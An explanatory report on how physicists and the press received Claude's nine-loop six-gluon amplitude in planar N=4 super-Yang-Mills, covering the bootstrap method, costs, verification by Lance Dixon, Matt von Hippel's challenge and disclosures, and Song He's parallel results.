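# How physicists and the press received Claude's nine-loop amplitude

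## What Claude computed and how it was announced

On 25 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude, its large language model (an AI system trained on text that can also write and run code), had computed the six-particle scattering amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory to nine loops. The human record, set in 2023, was eight loops. The announcement was a guest post, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), by Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science. Seven weeks earlier, in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), a post on his blog 4 gravitons, he had dared AI companies to solve this problem. Anthropic paid him for the time he spent on the announcement.

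### The amplitude and the theory

A scattering amplitude is a complex number that depends on the momenta of the particles in a collision, and the square of its size gives the probability of a particular outcome. In most theories nobody can write the amplitude down exactly, so physicists work it out as a series of quantum corrections. Each order of correction is called a loop, after the closed loops in the diagrams that represent it. Each additional loop makes the result more precise but much harder to compute. Von Hippel's rule of thumb in 4 gravitons is that the work grows exponentially, or even factorially, with the number of loops. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics go to five, according to *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) that is the most detailed press account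 of Claude's computation.

Nine loops are within reach only because the calculation is done in a special theory, planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, which is a highly symmetric relative of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. "N=4" counts its supersymmetries, and "planar" means that physicists take the number of colour charges to be very large, which leaves only the diagrams that one can draw on a flat sheet without crossings. The theory does not describe real particles, but physicists use it to test methods and occasionally learn something about QCD from it. Dixon and Li (2026) give an example in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*. For a process that resembles a Higgs boson turning into three gluons, the carriers of the strong force, the mathematically most complicated part of the QCD answer matches the N=4 answer through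 three loops, at least when the number of colours is large.

In a six-particle amplitude, either two particles collide and four come out, or three collide and three come out, as von Hippel explained on his blog, 4 gravitons (2016), when he was still working on the problem. Six is the smallest interesting number because the symmetries of the planar theory fix how the amplitude depends on the momenta for four or five particles. With six, the amplitude is an unknown function of three independent ratios of momenta.

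Nonzero six-particle amplitudes fall into two classes, which differ in the spin directions of the particles. Claude's result is in the class called MHV, for "maximally helicity violating", in which two gluons spin one way relative to their motion and four spin the other way, counting all six as outgoing. The other class, NMHV ("next-to-MHV"), has three of each. The amplitude is zero when all six gluons spin the same way or only one differs.

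### The bootstrap

The textbook way to compute an amplitude is to draw every diagram with the right number of loops and then integrate over every momentum that can circulate in them. The integrals are the bottleneck even in this simplified theory, according to McLeod's talk *Planar N = 4 at High Loops and Large Multiplicity* (2020). Since about 2011, specialists have therefore avoided them by using a method called the bootstrap. They write the amplitude as a sum of all candidate functions with unknown coefficients, then rule out candidates using known physical rules, each of which gives linear equations for the coefficients. The lecture notes *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) list the inputs: the type of function, the symmetries, and separate calculations of how the amplitude behaves in special limits. They also acknowledge that some of this input consists of educated guesses, so a bootstrapped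 answer needs to be checked against facts that were not used to derive it.

The candidates are polylogarithms, functions made by repeatedly integrating logarithm-like expressions, 2L times for an amplitude at L loops. Physicists work with them using the symbol, a list of "words" that records the integrations. For example, the dilogarithm Li₂(x) has the derivative −ln(1−x)/x, which is −ln(1−x) times the derivative of ln x, so its symbol is the single two-letter word (1−x) ⊗ x with coefficient −1. Functions that take more integrations have longer words, usually a great many of them, each with its own coefficient. The symbol drops constants, so Li₂(x) and Li₂(x) + π²/6 have the same symbol. An amplitude's symbol therefore gives its main mathematical structure, but recovering the full function takes more information.

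For six particles the alphabet has nine letters, which Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, set out in full. Three of them are the momentum ratios u, v and w. The first of these, for instance, is

u = s₁₂s₄₅ / (s₁₂₃s₃₄₅),

where s₁₂ is the square of the combined momentum of particles 1 and 2, and so on. Three more letters are 1−u, 1−v and 1−w. The last three, written y with a subscript u, v or w, are messier combinations, and a mirror reflection turns each into its inverse.

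Words at L loops have 2L letters, so there are 9² = 81 possible words at one loop, about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ (9¹⁶) at eight loops, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ (9¹⁸) at nine. A machine going through a billion words a second would need nearly five years to finish the nine-loop list.

Nobody goes through the whole list, because the rules shorten it first. The amplitude may jump only at physically meaningful values of the momenta, so every word must begin with u, v or w, which eliminates two-thirds of the words. Second derivatives must be the same whichever order they are taken in. The extended Steinmann relations forbid certain letters from appearing next to each other. By Dixon and Liu's count, these rules together impose 41 relations on the 81 possible pairs of neighbouring letters, leaving 40 independent pairs. Further constraints come from the symmetry under relabelling the particles, restrictions on how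 a word can end, and special limits, such as two particles flying off almost parallel, where other methods already give the answer. If the constraints are strong enough, only one function satisfies them all.

The remaining problem is still large. Dixon and Li themselves calculated a form factor, a simpler quantity related to the amplitude, in which a single source produces three particles. At eight loops its words have sixteen letters. They joined each of 1,495 possible front halves to each of 403 possible back halves, which gave 602,485 unknown numbers, and then solved for all of them.

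Claude's result is an integrated function of u, v and w, which no one had taken beyond eight loops. Calculations in the same theory have reached higher loop numbers, but only for four-particle integrands, which are exact expressions that still have to be integrated. Bourjaily, Heslop and Tran (2016) determined the four-particle integrand through ten loops, and others have since gone to twelve. Four particles also have none of the free ratios that make the six-particle case difficult.

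### The record from 2011 to 2023

Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California has contributed to every step of this record. He and two co-authors reached three loops in 2011. Results at four loops followed in 2014, at five in 2016, and at six and seven in 2019; von Hippel co-authored the 2016 and 2019 results. Specialists have both the MHV and NMHV amplitudes through seven loops, but only the MHV amplitude at eight, which Dixon and Liu reached in 2023.

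Dixon and Liu got there indirectly, by a route that matters for what Claude did later. On the surface in the space of the three ratios where (1−u−v−w)² = 4uvw, the three y letters equal 1 and drop out of the symbol. This leaves six letters, as many as the three-particle form factor has. On that surface, the symbol of the amplitude is the symbol of the form factor with every word written backwards. Physicists call this relation antipodal duality and had verified it through seven loops, but Dixon and Li say it is "not well understood".

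The form factor is easier to bootstrap, and a group that included Dixon had already computed it at eight loops. Its symbol has six words at one loop, twelve at two and 1.67 billion at eight. Dixon and Liu reversed every word, which gave them the amplitude on the surface, and then extended the result to all values of u, v and w. The extension left nine possible extra functions. They reduced these to three by imposing the symmetries, and fixed those three using the known behaviour of the amplitude at the point u = v = w = 0.

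Nine loops had been the obvious next target for three years, and Dixon and Li, the people best placed to reach it, expected to use the antipodal constraint. In their 2026 paper, written up from a talk in April, they called the constraint "indispensable" for going beyond eight loops.

A ninth loop is also of some use for physics. The series of loops in this theory should converge, unlike the series in QCD. If it does, each term should end up at roughly −16 times the one before (in the units specialists use for the strength of the force). Dixon and Li plotted these ratios for the form factor they had computed and found that, in one region of the momenta, they were close to −16 from the sixth loop on. For the six-particle amplitude at large u, the ratios were still shifting at eight loops, and a ninth shows whether they have begun to settle.

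### The run

Two physicists on Anthropic's staff took up the challenge in August. According to 新智元, they used Claude Science, the company's system for researchers, with the model Fable 5.1, and asked it in one sentence to compute the six-particle amplitude of the planar theory at nine loops. They then told Claude that they were going to bed and that it should keep working until someone stopped it, reporting every four to six hours. Claude worked for days, mostly with nobody watching.

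Most of the coverage used the phrase "one prompt", which is thus a fair description of how the run began. How much steering came afterwards is harder to tell from outside. Von Hippel writes in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), a question-and-answer post from the day of the announcement, that he has not seen the logs. He believes the staff, partly because they could look up details on the spot when he asked and partly because the feat fits what he would expect of the system. These are reasonable grounds for believing them, but weaker evidence than an audit would provide. The result does not depend on the staff's account, because a specialist can test a finished amplitude without knowing how it was produced.

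Von Hippel also stresses that Anthropic did not use an internal model, so other physicists can soon try similar problems and would discover any exaggeration. However, 新智元 dates the release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and the staff had told von Hippel of their success in late August. The model was public when the result was announced, but probably not when Claude did at least part of the work. His argument still holds because it depends on outsiders being able to use the model now.

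Claude computed the amplitude in two ways. First, it used the direct bootstrap in the space of six-particle functions, writing its own code in Python with SymPy, a free algebra library. It also computed the amplitude from the form factor using antipodal duality, as Dixon and Liu had done at eight loops.

On the form-factor route, the established procedure produces 1.85 million unknowns at nine loops, and the system of equations was at first too large for the machine's memory. Claude reduced the unknowns to 76,000 by using the duality to guess part of the answer in advance and adding the symmetries. It then applied the rules round by round, eliminating candidates until one solution remained. Claude did all the arithmetic in whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors, and could repeat it with different large primes as a check. This standard method keeps only each number's remainder after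 division by a large prime, so that the numbers stay manageable, and reconstructs the true coefficients at the end. Dixon and Li needed only one ten-digit prime for their eight-loop form factor. Translated back into the amplitude, Claude's result had more than 30 billion terms on the special surface alone, about eighteen times as many as at eight loops.

The two routes agreed. 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report for the Beijing newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that more than a hundred thousand nonzero coefficients all matched. That is far fewer than the 30 billion terms, presumably because it refers to a compressed form of the answer. Specialists rarely write a symbol out in full, and usually store it as nested derivatives, which take up far less room.

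The agreement between the two routes is strong evidence against slips in the code, since a wrong sign in one would be unlikely to reappear in the other. It is weaker evidence against a mistaken assumption, because the same model wrote both programs from the same papers, and both routes rely on much the same rules about letters and words. Catching that kind of error requires outside tests. Anthropic sent the result to Dixon, who ran such tests and confirmed it. If the direct route did not use antipodal duality, as 新智元's description suggests, then the duality has also passed a test at nine loops, and calling it "indispensable" was too pessimistic.

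Both of Claude's routes follow an established method. Von Hippel describes the problem as one with a clear recipe, which specialists had refined over several papers. Claude wrote the code, reduced the number of unknowns, and carried a long and error-prone calculation to the end. The files are on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Song He's group in Beijing had posted a set of nine-loop data there eight days before Anthropic's announcement, produced with some help from another AI model.

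### What it cost

Three prices are in circulation, and they differ by more than a factor of ten. They are prices for different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $100 | Processor time for the Python code on the direct route only: 96 processors for a week |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | One route, including the charge for running Claude, at the prices an ordinary customer pays |
| "A few thousand dollars" | Both routes together |

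The breakdown comes from 新智元 and fits what von Hippel wrote independently in 4 gravitons. He gives a figure of "$1,000 or so" and says that the language model accounted for 90% or more of the computing cost. Processor time of $100 is 5 to 10% of a total of $1,000 to $2,000, so his figure must be the price of one route. The $100 is best taken as a rough number, because it works out to about 0.6 cents per processor per hour, which is very cheap for rented machines.

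Von Hippel found the proportions odd, since a human who had written the code could have run the same calculation for about a tenth of the money. That comparison leaves out the human's salary, though, which would have been by far the largest item for a calculation that specialists had not finished in three years. Anthropic's figures, as the accounts describe them, also leave out the time of the two staff physicists and the cost of developing the model and Claude Science. A few thousand dollars is still the right estimate for a physicist wondering what it would take to try something similar.

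### Dates

- **7 August 2026:** Von Hippel publishes his challenge. The nine-loop amplitude is one of the problems he names.
- **Late August:** Two Anthropic physicists tell him that Claude has solved it.
- **1 September:** Dixon receives the result for checking, which takes him about two weeks. Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 on the same day.
- **Early September:** OpenAI announces a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Many of the reactions to Claude's amplitude have this much larger result in the background.
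- **17 September:** Song He and two colleagues post their data for two to nine loops on Zenodo.
- **25 September:** Anthropic publishes von Hippel's guest post, and he publishes his questions and answers on his own blog.
- **26 September:** 新智元's article appears in China.
- **29 September:** *Science and Technology Daily* carries its report.
- **1 October:** Anthropic publishes another guest post by a physicist, Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026). Matthew Schwartz describes looking for problems that suit the current models, and the toolkit for exact calculations, BootLoops, that came out of the search.

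## Matt von Hippel, who set the challenge

Von Hippel opened his 7 August 2026 post on 4 gravitons by observing that scholars are sceptical of AI until it gets to their field. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo proved them wrong. When AlphaFold overtook specialists at predicting how proteins fold, other scientists could point out that it had learned from a large amount of carefully labelled data, which their own fields lacked. Language models have since weakened that defence, because they can search the literature and loosely imitate the steps of a proof. Von Hippel then made the same kind of claim for his own field, knowing how earlier ones had fared. He wrote that scattering amplitudes were special, and that he would really start to worry once AI did something meaningful there.

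### The August challenge

He wanted AI to solve one of the field's big outstanding problems. He named two, the nine-loop amplitude and the question of whether N=8 supergravity, a highly symmetric quantum theory of gravity, diverges at seven loops. Attempts to treat gravity like the other forces usually give infinite answers at some loop order, and physicists have argued for decades about whether N=8 supergravity has the same problem. Seven loops is the first order at which its known symmetries allow an infinity. He would also have accepted a calculation one loop beyond the state of the art in gravitational-wave or particle-collider physics. He did not count the results AI had already produced in the field, which he put at the level of a student's work.

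In a later addition to *It Got to My Field*, von Hippel traces the nine-loop problem to conversations in June at Lancefest, a conference in honour of Lance Dixon, and above all to a talk by Anastasia Volovich. She had called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark for measuring any "AI takeover". So at least one other physicist had picked out this problem as a hard test two months before the blog post, and well before Anthropic had a result to advertise.

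Most people were arguing about whether AI can have new ideas, but von Hippel chose a calculation, partly because of concerns about AI's dangers. The most frightening predictions about AI tend to involve enormous computations, such as designing self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulating people by simulating their minds. Critics reply that nobody could build enough computers for that. If so, an AI could do such things only by finding a way around the shortage. Von Hippel looked for a small, harmless version of the same obstacle. He thought amplitudes researchers could in principle solve all of his problems with known methods and no new ideas if they had far more computing power. He asked AI companies to solve them with the computers that an ordinary academic can get. Success would show that computing power was not the limit everyone had expected it to be.

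In the guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel gives a different reason. Nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, so a mathematical breakthrough is difficult to grade. The difficulty of a computation seemed more definite to him. He had also heard well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years, and equally well-informed people say that language models were near their limits and would never do impressive work in physics. He is not an AI expert and could not settle that argument, but he could judge progress on a problem close to those he had worked on.

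The challenge had a weakness as a test of the danger von Hippel had in mind, because it asked for only one more loop. With careful programming, an AI can get past a single step, even an eighteenfold one, and still be unable to overcome exponential growth. The tenth loop will probably bring another large factor, and simulating a human mind would be a great many such steps away. AlphaFold, which von Hippel mentions only for its training data, is arguably a better example of what he feared, because it predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating the physics of folding.

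### What he concluded in September

When Claude produced the amplitude, von Hippel decided he had misjudged the problem. He had expected anyone without a lot of computing power to need a novel technique. But Claude used the published method, and Song He's group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

The modest amount of computing required supports his view. Ninety-six processors running for a week come to about 16,000 processor-hours, which many university clusters can supply. If that was enough for the direct route, then computing power, the limit that AI was supposed to overcome, cannot have been what held the specialists up, at least once someone had written efficient code.

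This undermines the August argument. Solving a problem without meeting a computational barrier shows nothing about whether an AI can get around one, so von Hippel says he learned little about the bigger questions. It also weakens his reason for preferring computation to ideas. He had thought the difficulty of a calculation was easier to judge in advance, but his estimate was badly wrong. Three weeks later he wrote that part of the punchline of the guest post was that he no longer has a clear idea of what is possible in the field.

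At one point in the run, Claude did a small version of what von Hippel had originally asked for, which was to overcome an expected computing limit with a better method. When the equations on the form-factor route outgrew the machine's memory, Claude found a way to shrink them. But it relied on relations that specialists already knew about, and they might well have found the same reduction if they had kept going.

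Claude's stamina impressed von Hippel. He stresses on 4 gravitons that the recipe is not easy, and he expects people to be surprised that an affordable program can follow it without much guidance. He was mostly not surprised, because he had kept up with what researchers were doing with these systems. He concludes, as a rule of thumb, that if you cannot solve a problem but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could, AI can probably solve it. The nine-loop amplitude fits this rule well, but one case is weak support for a general rule, and this one came with a decade of papers explaining the method and several ways to check the answer. Physicists whose problems have neither should expect worse results for the same money.

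He named quantum gravity as a problem outside the rule. In September he wrote that solving it is a question of "which bullets you're willing to bite", which technical skill does not decide. He moved some way from this position within weeks, when OpenAI announced that it had tackled the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the first step of another Millennium problem. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), he argues that physicists who shrug at such results rely on outdated intuitions. Rigorous proof used to be of little help to physicists because it often came long after they had moved on. AI has made it fast, since companies can train models on huge numbers of proofs that the programming language Lean checks automatically.

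Quantum gravity is relevant because many of its disputes are about theory. Researchers in loop quantum gravity believe their theory can describe a world like ours, while their critics think it gives a crumpled space and time that make no sense. If someone gave such a theory proper axioms, a proof might settle the matter, and a good enough AI might find the proof. Experiments would still have to decide which theory is true. But it now seemed to von Hippel that some of the bullets he had treated as a matter of taste in September could be theorems.

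The change fits the warning near the end of his September post. He does not think Anthropic could have done this six months earlier, and he says that anyone who believes the technology has a limit needs to argue for it. The six-month figure is his impression, since he reports no attempt with an older model.

### Fifteen million dollars and one thousand

Anthropic made its announcement only weeks after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and von Hippel expected readers to ask how the two compared. He said the amplitude was much easier and much cheaper. OpenAI had paid $15 million to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while Anthropic had paid "$1,000 or so" for a significant next step in an active research programme.

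The ratio of $15 million to $1,000 is 15,000 to one, or about 5,000 to one counting both of Claude's routes at, say, $3,000 together. The comparison is rough because the two sums may not cover the same things. The $1,000 covers one successful calculation, and von Hippel gives no breakdown of the $15 million. If Anthropic's staff also tried other problems from his list and failed, the average cost of a result like this one is higher than $1,000.

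None of these corrections comes close to closing a gap of several thousandfold, and his argument needs only rough figures. Very few organisations can spend $15 million on one theorem, and the Millennium Prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem is only $1 million. By contrast, von Hippel used to apply for grants that budgeted more than $1,000 a year for travel. The Navier–Stokes result therefore better shows how far AI can go with a rich company's funding, while the amplitude better shows what a theorist can do this year on a small budget. He claims no more than this, since the amplitude tells us little about whether AI can achieve breakthroughs that define a field.

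The language model accounted for 90% or more of the computing bill, which "feels nuts" to von Hippel because he takes it to mean that the work used ten times more computer power than a human programmer's code would have needed. But the tenfold difference is in price. Claude's price also covers the company's other costs and any profit margin, and the model runs on different chips from the Python code, so the ratio in electricity or arithmetic operations could be quite different.

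The split in spending suggests that the problem was hard mainly because of the programming. Von Hippel had offered it in August as a problem that was hard for computers, and he had expected the calculation to be out of reach, but it cost about $100. Most of the rest of the money paid for Claude to work out what to calculate and to write and correct the programs.

It also follows that a second run should be far cheaper than the first, because anyone who had Claude's programs could repeat the direct calculation and pay only for processor time. But Anthropic's physicists have not released the programs, according to *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов* (2026), an article by the Russian computer-security site SecurityLab. They published the data, reference values and a description of the checks. Another group that wants working code will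 have to write its own or pay for a language model to write it again.

### How far to trust him

Anthropic paid von Hippel, who assessed its result, for his guest post. The guest post discloses this at the end, and von Hippel made it the first question in the post on his own blog. He explains that he is a freelance writer with no salary, so time spent on the guest post was time taken from journalism. He charged a bit more than lower-paying magazines would have paid him for the same hours, and a bit less than higher-paying ones. He does not expect a longer business relationship with the company.

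The fee was the going rate, which gave von Hippel little motive to lie, since he could have earned about as much elsewhere. But the announcement also sent new readers to his blog, whom he welcomes in the first line of his post, and it made him the writer whose challenge a leading AI company had accepted. Both give him some reason to present the result as important. Still, he claimed less than someone writing an advertisement would have. He called the problem much easier than a Millennium problem, credited the rival group, and said he had learned little about the larger questions.

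Von Hippel told Anthropic beforehand that he would give his own opinion and that it could propose only light edits. By his account, the company asked him to clarify a few things and explain more of the science, and he did not change the message. He avoided signing anything, even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could tell readers if the company overstepped. This makes his statement that it did not somewhat more credible, because such an agreement might have kept him from saying otherwise. The arrangement does not remove selection bias, though, because Anthropic approached him when it already had a success to report, and he had already said publicly that such a success would make him take notice.

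He is a much weaker witness to the run itself, because he had not seen the model's logs. He says he would ask for them if a reason for suspicion came up, and admits he did not start out sceptical. The staff answered his questions quickly, which suggests that records of the run exist and that the staff knew them well. But this is poor evidence of how often a human stepped in, because a closely supervised run would leave records too. His impression that the staff were not pushing a polished message is even weaker evidence, since people can be sincere and still forget how much help they gave.

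Von Hippel gives more weight to the plausibility of the story. That is a sensible way to decide whether to believe people, but a reader who accepts the account because it fits what Claude could already do cannot also treat it as striking new evidence of Claude's abilities.

His best argument remains that other physicists can use the same model and check for themselves. They can examine the answer. SecurityLab reports that Claude's procedure also reproduced the known eight-loop result, and that a thousand randomly chosen coefficients all matched the published ones. But SecurityLab also notes that only one calculation so far gives the nine-loop amplitude as a complete function. The other checks cover parts of it and individual coefficients. 张 wrote in late September that physicists still had to examine the details of the method for themselves.

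The claim that Claude worked almost alone is harder to test from outside. Physicists can give the same model the same prompt, but a language model's output varies between runs, so one failed attempt would prove little. Many failures would count against the claim. Von Hippel's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a gross exaggeration will come to light, but a weaker reason to believe every detail about the prompt and the sleeping physicists.

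After the guest post, some readers wrote to von Hippel about even more impressive things they said they had achieved with AI, which journals and the moderators of the preprint server arXiv would not acknowledge. He replied on 16 October in 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* (2026) that he no longer follows the field closely enough to verify anything in detail, even on topics he used to research. He argued that only a few people can evaluate any good idea, and that they are the people who write the papers on the subject. In his view, someone who does not know whom to contact has probably not read those papers, and is more likely to have been taken in by nonsense. He added that even as a journalist he is not supposed to judge a result by himself, and has to find an independent expert who will speak well of it.

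By that standard, he is a good source on how the problem looked to someone who had worked on the five-, six- and seven-loop calculations, and on his own dealings with Anthropic. Like everyone else, he relies on Dixon to judge whether the amplitude is correct.

### Solving first and asking afterwards

Von Hippel's one complaint about Anthropic is that its staff solved the problem on their own and only then contacted Dixon. He had expected the reverse, because until then AI companies had mostly talked to an academic before trying to solve a problem. His example is OpenAI's paper on gluon amplitudes from earlier in the year. He was "more than a little blindsided", and he counts himself lucky that Dixon does not seem angry with him.

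Von Hippel bears some of the responsibility, and he himself asks whether it was reckless to post such a problem in public. In his defence, he says he wrote the challenge before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when the custom of asking first still seemed to hold. But his August post dared AI companies to solve a named problem with limited computing power. It did not ask them to consult anyone, and Anthropic's physicists met its terms as written.

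Afterwards, von Hippel asked them to contact one of the scientists involved before attempting any of the other problems in the post. He says this would be polite and would also ensure that they understand the problem correctly and have a plan for verifying the result. He points out that they happened to choose a challenge that was particularly easy to verify. He does not report their answer.

His point about verification is the strongest part of his case, as his own list shows. A nine-loop amplitude is a huge function that has to behave correctly in many special limits, so a mistake has many chances to show up. The supergravity problem is to determine whether the coefficient of one possible infinity is zero. An error in such a long calculation could make a zero coefficient come out nonzero without leaving any obvious trace, and outsiders might have to redo most of the work to find it. Agreeing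 on intermediate checks with a specialist in advance would help a great deal with a problem like that.

He does not discuss an argument against consulting Dixon beforehand. If Dixon had advised Anthropic, nobody could have told how much of the success was Claude's, and the run would have been a poorer answer to a challenge about what AI can do. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by consulting specialists about the checks and keeping their advice on method away from the model. It would still have had to tell them that it was about to start on their problem, which is the main thing courtesy required. Researchers who had spent years on the ninth loop could then have decided whether to join in, hurry up or work on something else.

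Bringing in outside scientists before publication can also cause resentment, as happened with the Yang–Mills announcement that autumn. OpenAI took its result to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who put together a team to check it. The team decided to release nothing until it had finished checking and written a decent explanation. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence objected that everyone should have a fair chance to study the result immediately. Von Hippel saw some logic in waiting but found it hard to argue against openness. He suggested, not entirely seriously, that OpenAI hold back the paper and release the Lean version.

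He also thought that OpenAI had gone to Gross largely to win the approval of a leading physicist. Anthropic may have had a similar motive when it sent its amplitude to Dixon and invited von Hippel to write about it. But Gross is not known for the kind of mathematics that OpenAI's result involves, while Dixon had held the eight-loop record and was about as likely as anyone to find a mistake.

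## Lance Dixon and Song He, specialists in the same calculation

Dixon counts 1 September 2026, when Anthropic sent him Claude's nine-loop amplitude, as the day AI reached him. He wrote that most of the theoretical physicists he knows had already accepted that language models would upend physics sooner or later, but did not know when their turn would come. 新智元 published the remark in Chinese translation.

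The result hit him harder because his group had been trying to reach nine loops since it finished the eighth in 2023, and had not found a way. In the spring he and Li had called the antipodal constraint indispensable beyond eight loops, which implies they thought a direct nine-loop bootstrap was too hard, but Claude then did one. 新智元 likens the calculation to a house of cards or a soufflé, because one wrong sign in the code ruins everything that depends on it.

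### Scooped twice

Dixon says he is not heartbroken, and gives two reasons. The first is that his group was already training its own transformers, the kind of neural network behind Claude and other language models, to predict amplitudes at higher loops. A symbol is a long table of words with whole-number coefficients, so a network trained on enough of the table can try to predict the rest. The predictions depend on regularities in the table, and there are many. Dixon's *List of Publications* includes a 2025 paper on recurrent features of amplitudes in this theory, written with Kyle Cranmer and four others. The group could use unreliable predictions because it had tools to test any candidate answer. Dixon had already planned to take answers from a machine and check them, so he had little reason to object when a different machine supplied one. He estimates that Claude is roughly a million times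 the size of his group's models.

The group's transformers were meant to predict the answer, whereas Claude wrote programs that derive it. Those programs would give the same results if a human had written them. Dixon's project was based on the idea that a network might find patterns in the numbers that people had missed, and Claude's success doesn't show whether one can.

His second reason is that Claude used only methods that he and his collaborators had developed, and even gave the answer in their file format, which he guesses was Claude being polite. He wrote that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was checking all of the group's earlier work. This claim has some merit, because the nine-loop equations use the rules and many of the results from the earlier papers. There are far more equations than unknowns, so a mistake in those inputs would probably have left the equations with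 no solution.

He also wrote that, apart from himself and his co-authors, Claude may understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone. This was generous from someone who had just lost a race, and the run supports at least part of it. The papers evidently contain enough for a reader to write working code from scratch and go one loop further. That is a good test of how well a paper describes its method, but few papers in theoretical physics get it because hardly anybody has the patience to rebuild a calculation of this size.

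Cranmer took it harder, writing on X that he had just discovered Anthropic had scooped his group and was still digesting it. He said he was not too surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to put into the problem. The computing bill was small, which suggests that the specialists mainly lacked people who could spend months on the code.

Song He's group then told Dixon that it had also reached nine loops. Dixon joked that people seemed to enjoy bringing him this news, and that first a machine had scooped him, and then humans and a machine together.

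He calls it a huge victory that language models can carry out the complicated recipes physicists have devised and organise the computation. He thinks the deeper shock will come when they propose new physical principles before humans do. Nobody involved claims that happened with the nine-loop amplitude, though some mathematicians might say models had reached the equivalent point in their own subject by the autumn.

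### What two weeks of checking can settle

The file format matters more than Dixon's joke about politeness suggests, because his group's existing programs could presumably read Claude's answer directly. The group publishes its earlier amplitudes in computer-readable form on SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes* page. The files there specify each function by its derivatives and its value at one point. The dilogarithm, for example, would be specified by its derivative and its value of 0 at x = 0. The derivatives of an amplitude are simpler functions, with one fewer integration, and are specified in the same way. SLAC uses u = v = w = 1 as the reference point.

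At nine loops there are eighteen layers of derivatives. Claude's answer includes these and the values at the reference point, so a physicist can compute a number from given values of u, v and w, which a symbol alone does not allow.

A checker can test whether the function matches the separately known limits, both for nearly parallel particles and at the point where all three ratios vanish. A checker can also evaluate the function at ordinary values of the momenta and see whether the ratio of the ninth term to the eighth continues the trend towards −16. A function with a wrong coefficient might pass one of these tests, but would be very unlikely to pass all of them. 新智元 reports that Dixon checked the result for two weeks and found it correct, but doesn't list the tests he ran.

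His group invented most of the rules about which letters may stand next to each other, and some of those rules are well-supported guesses. If one of them fails for the first time at nine loops, Claude imposed a false condition, and a checker who looked only at whether the answer obeyed the rules would have approved it. The limits come from separate theoretical arguments, so they offer some protection. Every bootstrapped amplitude since 2011 has carried the same risk, including Dixon and Liu's eight-loop result, and the method has not yet been shown to fail.

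So we can be confident that the amplitude is right, but the same check doesn't show how much help Claude had. The function would be equally correct if Claude had found it while two physicists slept or if they had corrected its course every hour, and only the logs could show which happened. Dixon did not watch the run, and his remark about how well Claude understands his papers is an inference from the finished product. The file format is also weak evidence, because Claude may have copied it from the public files to test its code at lower loops, or somebody at Anthropic may have asked for it because they knew who would check the answer.

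Dixon had an interest in either outcome. He had spent years on the problem and would have kept his record if he had found an error. But Claude's success is also a success for the method he has spent fifteen years building, and the announcement brought that method more readers than it has ever had. 新智元 and 张 mention no payment to Dixon like the one to von Hippel, and 张 calls his verification independent. Any fee would be a reason to discount his praise much more than his verdict, because the files are public and other specialists can repeat the tests. He would also be foolish to risk his reputation on a function that a colleague could refute in an afternoon.

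### Song He's nine and ten loops

新智元 writes that von Hippel heard from Song He's group only days after Anthropic contacted him. Song He works at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and specialists know him for the Cachazo–He–Yuan formalism, a compact way of writing amplitudes. With two students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing, he obtained the nine-loop symbols of both the MHV and the NMHV amplitude. The fullest account is an interview by 韩 (2026), *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, which the newspaper *China Science Daily* published on 1 October. By then the group had also finished both symbols at ten loops.

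Anthropic's announcement concerned only MHV, so the NMHV half of this is easy to overlook. NMHV is harder because it takes more than one function to describe, and it has usually been calculated to fewer loops. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reached seven loops for MHV but only six for NMHV. Specialists had since reached seven for NMHV. He's group therefore moved the symbol-level record from eight loops to ten for MHV, and from seven to ten for NMHV.

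Li and Jing's main contribution was to use the problem's symmetries at every step. In a bootstrap, physicists usually build a large space of candidate functions, then use symmetry near the end to throw out candidates or check the answer. The students used it from the beginning to break the problem into smaller parts, which saves memory and avoids repeating work.

A textbook example shows how symmetry reduces the work. Suppose a function of u and v has 1,000 unknown coefficients, and the equations for them stay the same when u and v trade places. Any function is the sum of a part that stays the same under the swap and a part that changes sign, and the equations never mix the two. The system therefore splits into two systems of about 500 unknowns each. Ordinary elimination takes on the order of n³ steps for n equations, so solving both smaller systems takes a quarter of the work, and storing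 them takes half the memory. If the answer is known to be symmetric, one only has to solve the system for the symmetric part, which takes an eighth of the original work.

The six-particle problem offers more than one swap, because there are six ways to order u, v and w, and the MHV amplitude is the same for all of them. The derivatives of a symmetric function need not be symmetric themselves, which makes the symmetry harder to use. But swapping u and v turns the derivative in one direction into the derivative in another, so a program that has worked out one can get the other by relabelling. Imposing the symmetry only at the last step means carrying all these duplicates through every layer of the calculation. The real equations consist mostly of zeros, so the savings from using symmetry do not follow the n³ formula exactly. With the new method, the group can build the candidate space for high-loop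 calculations on a single workstation.

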